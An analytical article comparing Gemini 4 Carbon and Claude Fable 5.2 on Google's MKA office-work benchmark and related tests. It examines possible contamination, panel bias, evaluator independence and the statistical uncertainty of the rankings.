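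Keeping the tasks private stops other companies from training on them, but Google still has them. Singh and colleagues don't say when the experts wrote the tasks, whether Google kept them out of Gemini's training data, or whether the people training Carbon could see them. They were in contact with colleagues across Gemini, whom they thank for feedback throughout the project.

A small leak could matter in such a close contest. If Carbon had trained on ten of the 200 tasks and scored 40 points higher on each as a result, its average would rise by two points. Artificial Analysis would find the same inflated score, because it uses the same tasks.

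Google's rivals have probably received some of the private material too. Testing Fable normally means sending the requests and files to Anthropic's servers, and marking with GPT-6 Luna means sending the rubrics to OpenAI's. This probably did not affect the November results, because the models were already finished or nearly finished, but it could affect later models if the companies' agreements allowed them to train on that data.

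Google could also have helped Carbon without using the test itself, by hiring similar experts to write similar training tasks. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that AI companies target whatever people measure, and that he wouldn't call this cheating. Targeting a test can be very effective. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Chatbot Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. In an experiment, training on a limited amount of such data improved scores by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions.

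That was the largest gain, and it came on a very different test, so it doesn't show how much practice would help on MKA. Practice might also make Carbon better at real visual office work, in which case it would deserve the higher score. It would be a problem if practice mainly taught Carbon to do what MKA's rubrics reward, such as stating every intermediate figure, without making its reports more useful.

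One way to look for either problem is to have outsiders write new tasks and see whether Carbon does worse against Fable on those than on Google's. This would take many tasks because scores vary so much. Even with 200, an unfair advantage would have to be about 6.5 points or more to have an 80% chance of being detected.

### Two Gemini models on the panel

Google used four older models to separate the harder "climb" checks from the easier ones, and two of them were Gemini models. Including them more likely hurt Carbon than helped it.

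One panel model's failures are enough to make a check hard, and the panel has two Gemini models but only one Claude model. If Carbon shares some of its predecessors' weaknesses, the hard group will therefore contain more of the checks that Carbon tends to fail.

Suppose a test has 100 equally weighted checks, and a new Gemini model and a new Claude model each pass 80. Each model passes all the easy checks, half of those that are hard for every model, half of those in its own family's weak areas, and all of those in the other family's weak areas.

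| Invented checks | Number | Labelled hard | Hard checks the new Gemini passes | Hard checks the new Claude passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for everyone | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak area for Gemini | 20 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Weak area for Claude | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Hard for everyone | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 28 (61%) | 31 (67%) |

The two older Gemini models together fail 16 checks in their family's weak area, while the one older Claude model fails 10. The two new models are equally good overall, but the new Claude model leads by more than six points on the hard checks.

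The effect could reverse if Google had trained Carbon specifically to fix its predecessors' failures, because the hard group would then contain many checks on which Carbon had improved. The published scores can't show which happened. Fable's lead is larger on the harder checks than overall, but almost any split that removed checks both models nearly always pass would also give a larger lead.

Singh and colleagues list the panel's two Gemini models as a limitation. The simplest check is the overall score, which doesn't depend on the panel and ranks the four models in the same order as the harder score. Google could also remove one Gemini model from the panel and recalculate the harder score without rerunning any agents.

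### Gemini's part in making the test

Singh and colleagues thank two of Google's models, Carbon and Argon, as "AI co-authors, coding collaborators, and editors". The models helped design the benchmark, analyse the results and write the report, so Carbon was tested on a benchmark it had helped design.

This wouldn't have let Carbon remember the answers. A model doesn't retain what it reads in one session unless its developer later gives it a record of that session or trains it on one. The help with design is a more realistic concern. If Carbon edited the requests, it might find their wording easier to follow than other models would. If it tried out draft tasks and the researchers dropped those that confused it, the remaining tasks would suit it better. Human experts wrote the tasks and rubrics, but Singh and colleagues don't describe what the Gemini models contributed.

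The acknowledgement is also relevant to contamination. A working version of Carbon existed while Google was still designing the benchmark, so at least some of its training happened before the test was complete. Google could have trained Carbon further afterwards.

### A rival in first place

Google reported in the first paragraph of its paper that Anthropic's model beat Google's own. This is good evidence that its researchers didn't crudely manipulate the test to make Carbon win.

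OpenAI had done the same a year earlier, when *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 above OpenAI's own GPT-5. These two cases show that developers sometimes publish results that favour a competitor, but not how often, because a company can quietly drop a benchmark on which its model does badly.

Google also had less to lose from finishing behind Fable than a company with no other selling point, because it could still promote Carbon's low cost at launch.

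We can't tell from Carbon's rank how much help it had. If its score on the harder checks were three points too high, its true score would be about 51%, and Fable would still come first, with a real lead of about five points. Carbon's second place is much less secure because it beat Claude Opus 5.5 by only 1.3 points on the harder checks and 0.9 overall, so even a small unfair advantage could have lifted it from third.

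### How independent is Artificial Analysis?

Artificial Analysis runs the leaderboard, but it also launched the test with Google. Its founders told Latent Space that nobody pays to appear on its public rankings. The company earns money from reports for businesses and from private testing, including for companies that build AI, so it may be ranking some of its own customers.

An AI company could give Artificial Analysis private access to a better model than the one the public gets. To guard against this, Artificial Analysis repeats its tests through accounts the company can't recognise. Hill-Smith said no AI company had objected, because each wants to know that its competitors can't cheat either. The check could matter for Carbon, which went on general sale only on the day Artificial Analysis published its score. The announcement doesn't mention such a check for MKA.

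In the same announcement, Artificial Analysis thanked Google for bringing the benchmark "exclusively" to its site. This gives Artificial Analysis a leaderboard its competitors don't have and a reason to stay on good terms with Google. Neither company says whether either paid the other. But Artificial Analysis listed Fable's lead as its first key result and noted Sol's low cost, neither of which helped Google. According to its methodology page, it also leaves MKA out of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, so MKA doesn't affect the company's main ranking.

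Artificial Analysis can only check how the models ran, however independent it is. It uses Google's tasks and rubrics and the same AI marker, so its results would reproduce any bias in them.

### What outsiders can check

Google has published more about MKA than many developers publish about their benchmarks. Anyone can read the marker's full instructions, download the harness and see confidence intervals for the main scores. Stanford HAI reports that audits found many widely used benchmarks had poor documentation, no tests of statistical significance and no scripts for repeating the results.

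Anyone can also run the ten public tasks. At Google's average costs, this would cost about $350 with Fable and $56 with Carbon, plus marking. An expert could judge whether the requests are realistic and whether the rubrics reward the right things. But ten tasks are far too few to check the ranking, because a run could reliably show only a gap of about 20 points or more between the two models. The public tasks may also not be typical of the private ones, because Google chose which to release.

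Outsiders can't inspect the 200 private tasks, the work the agents submitted or Carbon's training data. Google could keep all of these private and still publish each model's score on every task, identifying the tasks only by number. Researchers could then check the confidence intervals and see whether a few unusual tasks account for Carbon's position. The scores wouldn't show whether Carbon had trained on the tasks, so Google would also need to say when the experts wrote them and who had access.

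Stanford HAI describes a more ambitious proposal from Cheng and colleagues (2025), in which the research community would run supervised tests in secure conditions and regularly replace the questions. If Google had entered Carbon in such a test, its researchers would not have written the questions or seen them beforehand.

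## Do other results rank the two models the same way?

Claude Fable 5.2 also scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on the other tests that include both models, usually by a wider margin than on MKA. Carbon took first place on two respected tests in the weeks before MKA appeared, but Fable 5.2 wasn't out yet.

### Sectors and file types within MKA

Artificial Analysis broke its MKA results down by sector. Fable led in engineering, business, software and data, and logistics and mapping. It tied for first in finance with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 led in education and construction, and Sonnet 5.5 narrowly led in law and government. Carbon led in healthcare, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon led in science.

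Twenty tasks per sector are too few for a hospital to choose Carbon on this basis. With a tenth of the tasks, a confidence interval is about 3.2 times as wide (the square root of 10). On the harder checks, Fable's interval grows from 3.6 points on either side to about 11.5, and Carbon's from 3.2 to about 10.2. The margin of error for the gap between the two models is about 10 points. If Fable were 2.2 points better in every sector, Carbon would still score higher in about a third of them by chance.

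Argon's win in science looks like luck of this kind, because Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis' main index.

The results by type of finished file have the same weakness. The table combines the leaders Artificial Analysis named with the task counts from Singh and colleagues. The last column estimates the lead needed for statistical significance, assuming the gap between two models varies from task to task as much as it did between Fable and Carbon.

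| Finished file | Tasks | Leader on the harder checks | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 45 | Fable 5.2 | 7 points |
| Word document | 42 | Fable 5.2 | 7 points |
| Slide deck | 34 | Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 8 points |
| Spreadsheet | 32 | Fable 5.2, narrowly | 8 points |
| Plain text | 30 (6 as separate files) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 points (19 for 6 tasks) |
| Image | 9 | Argon and Carbon | 15 points |

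Fable's wins in four formats add little information beyond its overall result, since those formats account for 153 of the 200 tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, was the surprising winner on plain text, but its win means almost nothing if Artificial Analysis counted only the six tasks that require a separate text file. No model scored above 52% on Word documents, so a firm that needs Word reports can expect somewhat more corrections than the overall scores suggest.

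### Tests that include both models

Artificial Analysis has scored both models on its Coding Agent Index and on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has scored them on GDPx, a set of 206 very difficult professional tasks.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Carbon | Fable's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MKA, harder checks | 57% | 54% | About 2 |
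| Intelligence Index | 65 | 59 or 60 | 5 or 6 |
| Coding Agent Index | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| GDPx | 16.4% | 10.9% | 5.5 |

Carbon's Intelligence Index score is uncertain by a point because of rounding. Carbon scored 59 at its launch in October, on version 5 of the index. Version 5.0.1 has the same nine tests and weights. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Google's newer Neon model at 61, one point ahead of Carbon, which implies a score of 60 for Carbon.

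Versions matter more for the Coding Agent Index. In November, Fable scored 58 on it and Carbon scored 55. Carbon had scored 59 in October, but Opus 5.5's score also fell between those dates, from 62 to 58, so Artificial Analysis had probably changed the test. Each model worked in its maker's own coding software, so part of the gap may come from the software. Fable also ran at "xhigh" effort, one level below the "max" setting it had on MKA.

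Neither index closely matches visual office work. According to Artificial Analysis, the Intelligence Index is mainly text, and only a quarter of it is knowledge work. Fable's lead on that index is better evidence of skill in coding and science than in reading a floor plan.

Carbon's speed advantage is also much smaller on the index than on MKA. An average index task took Fable 44 minutes and Carbon about 36, while an average MKA task took Fable 83 minutes and Carbon 29. Carbon writes about 57 tokens a second and Fable writes 103, so Carbon finishes much sooner only when it writes far fewer tokens.

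### GDPx and the effect of refusals

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they chose fields for *GDPx* where the most capable models could earn the most money, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and quantitative trading. They left out government, real estate and insurance, so the test has little in common with MKA apart from finance and law. Nearly every model scored zero in those two fields when *GDPx* launched.

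In early November, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard had Opus 5.5 first with 12.0%, Carbon second with 10.9% and Fable 5.1 fifth with 8.5%. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 ranked above Carbon, with Fable 5.2 second and Carbon fifth. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 19.3%.

Fable's lead of 5.5 points is large next to scores this low, but it isn't conclusive. If each model attempted every task once, with no partial credit, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.4 points if the two models' results were uncorrelated and 2.4 if their correlation were 0.5. The lead would then be 1.6 to 2.3 standard errors, a range that includes the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The evidence would be stronger if the scores included partial credit or averaged repeated runs.

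Safety measures affect the ranking too. AI companies use classifiers, programs that block dangerous-looking requests, and a blocked task gets no credit. Kan and colleagues say this lowered the overall scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and they think weaker classifiers probably explain Carbon's first place in biology at launch. They also published a ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended), the three fields where classifiers sometimes intervene. In the early November version of that ranking, GPT-6 Astra moved into first place and two more models overtook Carbon, according to HelenTech's Japanese news article *Gemini 4 Carbon、GDPx ベンチマークで 2 位。1 タスクあたりのコストは 16 ドル強*.

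Refusals could also have lowered Fable's scores in MKA's healthcare and science sectors, because a refused task scores zero there too. Each sector has 20 tasks, so if Fable refuses one on which it would have scored 57%, its sector average falls by nearly three points. A hospital using Fable would still face refusals, so it makes sense to count them when choosing a model, but they don't mean that Fable reads scans badly.

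Carbon was again much cheaper than its closest rival, at just over $16 per GDPx task compared with about $51 for Opus 5.5, according to HelenTech. By late November, though, every model on the cost frontier was OpenAI's except DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at the cheap end.

### The tests closest to MKA

Some tests are more like MKA, but their published results don't allow a direct comparison of Fable 5.2 and Carbon.

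Carbon came first on VIALS-AA, the test with questions about scientific images. Artificial Analysis found that it answered 103 of the 161 questions (64%) correctly in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so for 101, and Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring Anthropic model, scored 61%. These gaps are small, and the results were published on 6 November, three days before Fable 5.2 came out. The results are consistent with the Google models' wins in science and healthcare on MKA, so those wins may not be entirely luck.

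Google's models also seem good at reading charts. Chartography tests how well models read specialised charts such as contour maps and Sankey diagrams. In results published alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark for tax agents, Argon scored 71.6% on Chartography, Opus 5.5 66.3% and Fable 5.1 46.2%. Anthropic says it improved Fable's vision in version 5.2, so Fable 5.1's score is a poor guide to the new model.

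Carbon did less well on AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks set in long business projects. The agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files, such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, without internet access. Carbon's Elo rating was 1609 at launch, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro (1678), Meta's Muse Wonder (1659) and Grok 4.7 (1638). With a 69-point lead, Kimi would be expected to win about 60% of comparisons with Carbon, but it was well behind Carbon on VIALS-AA.

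The type of work partly explains this, since Carbon is better at interpreting images than at assembling a business report from a large archive. Scoring also matters. On MKA, the autorater mostly checks facts against a list, while on AA-Briefcase, AI judges also compare two reports and choose the one with the deeper analysis or the more professional appearance. Carbon was rated 1598 for presentation and 1671 for analysis. Fable 5.2 may not excel at presentation either, because Sonnet 5.5 held the top presentation rating, 1726, until Neon passed it on 18 November.

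Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh, so the extra effort didn't help, just as max effort didn't help Fable on FrontierCode. Carbon scored 28.4% at high effort. With 100 questions, differences of about five points could be chance.

None of these tests measures how often an agent invents facts in an office report, an error that MKA's autorater can miss. The closest is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Carbon's rate was 11% at launch, compared with 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This may be an advantage in work that nobody checks closely, though the questions don't involve files and the comparison predates Fable 5.2.

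### Newer models on the MKA leaderboard

Fable was still first on MKA on 18 November, but Carbon was no longer second. Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 4 Neon scored 56% on the harder checks, two points above Carbon and one below Fable. It described Neon as "on par with the leader", which is fair, since Google's intervals suggest that gaps of up to about three points between leading models could be due to chance. For the same reason, Neon may be no better than Carbon at this work.

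Neon is likely to be cheaper than Carbon. Google's standard token price is 25% lower for Neon, and on the Intelligence Index Neon cost 17% less per task, even though it wrote about 15% more. It also took 21 minutes per task, compared with Carbon's 36. If Neon were also 17% cheaper on MKA, it would cost about $5.20 a task by Artificial Analysis' figures, roughly a sixth of what Fable costs.

A search in early December found no MKA score for GPT-6.2 Astra. It could compete for first place, since it leads GDPx and was second to Fable on the Intelligence Index. But the earlier GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models in Google's report, so strong results on other tests may not carry over to visual office work.

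### What a buyer can take from this

Fable's lead on several different tests makes it more likely that its small lead on MKA is real, but that lead is still small. A firm with hard programming or research problems could reasonably pay for Fable, while one that mainly needs reports from drawings and charts should probably start with Neon or Carbon.

A trial on the firm's own files would show how long its staff need to correct each model's work, which no public test measures. The firm could give both models the same files from jobs it has already finished, so that it knows the right answers. The people correcting the results shouldn't know which model produced them. The trial would also use the software, effort setting and safety restrictions that the firm would have in practice.

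In the earlier example of experts who cost $60 an hour, Fable has to save half an hour of corrections per job to justify its price. If the time saved typically varies by an hour from job to job, a trial of 20 jobs would measure the average saving to within about 26 minutes. An average above 56 minutes would be good evidence for choosing Fable, and one below four minutes would be good evidence against it. If the average fell in between, the firm would need to try more jobs or accept some risk of choosing the wrong model.
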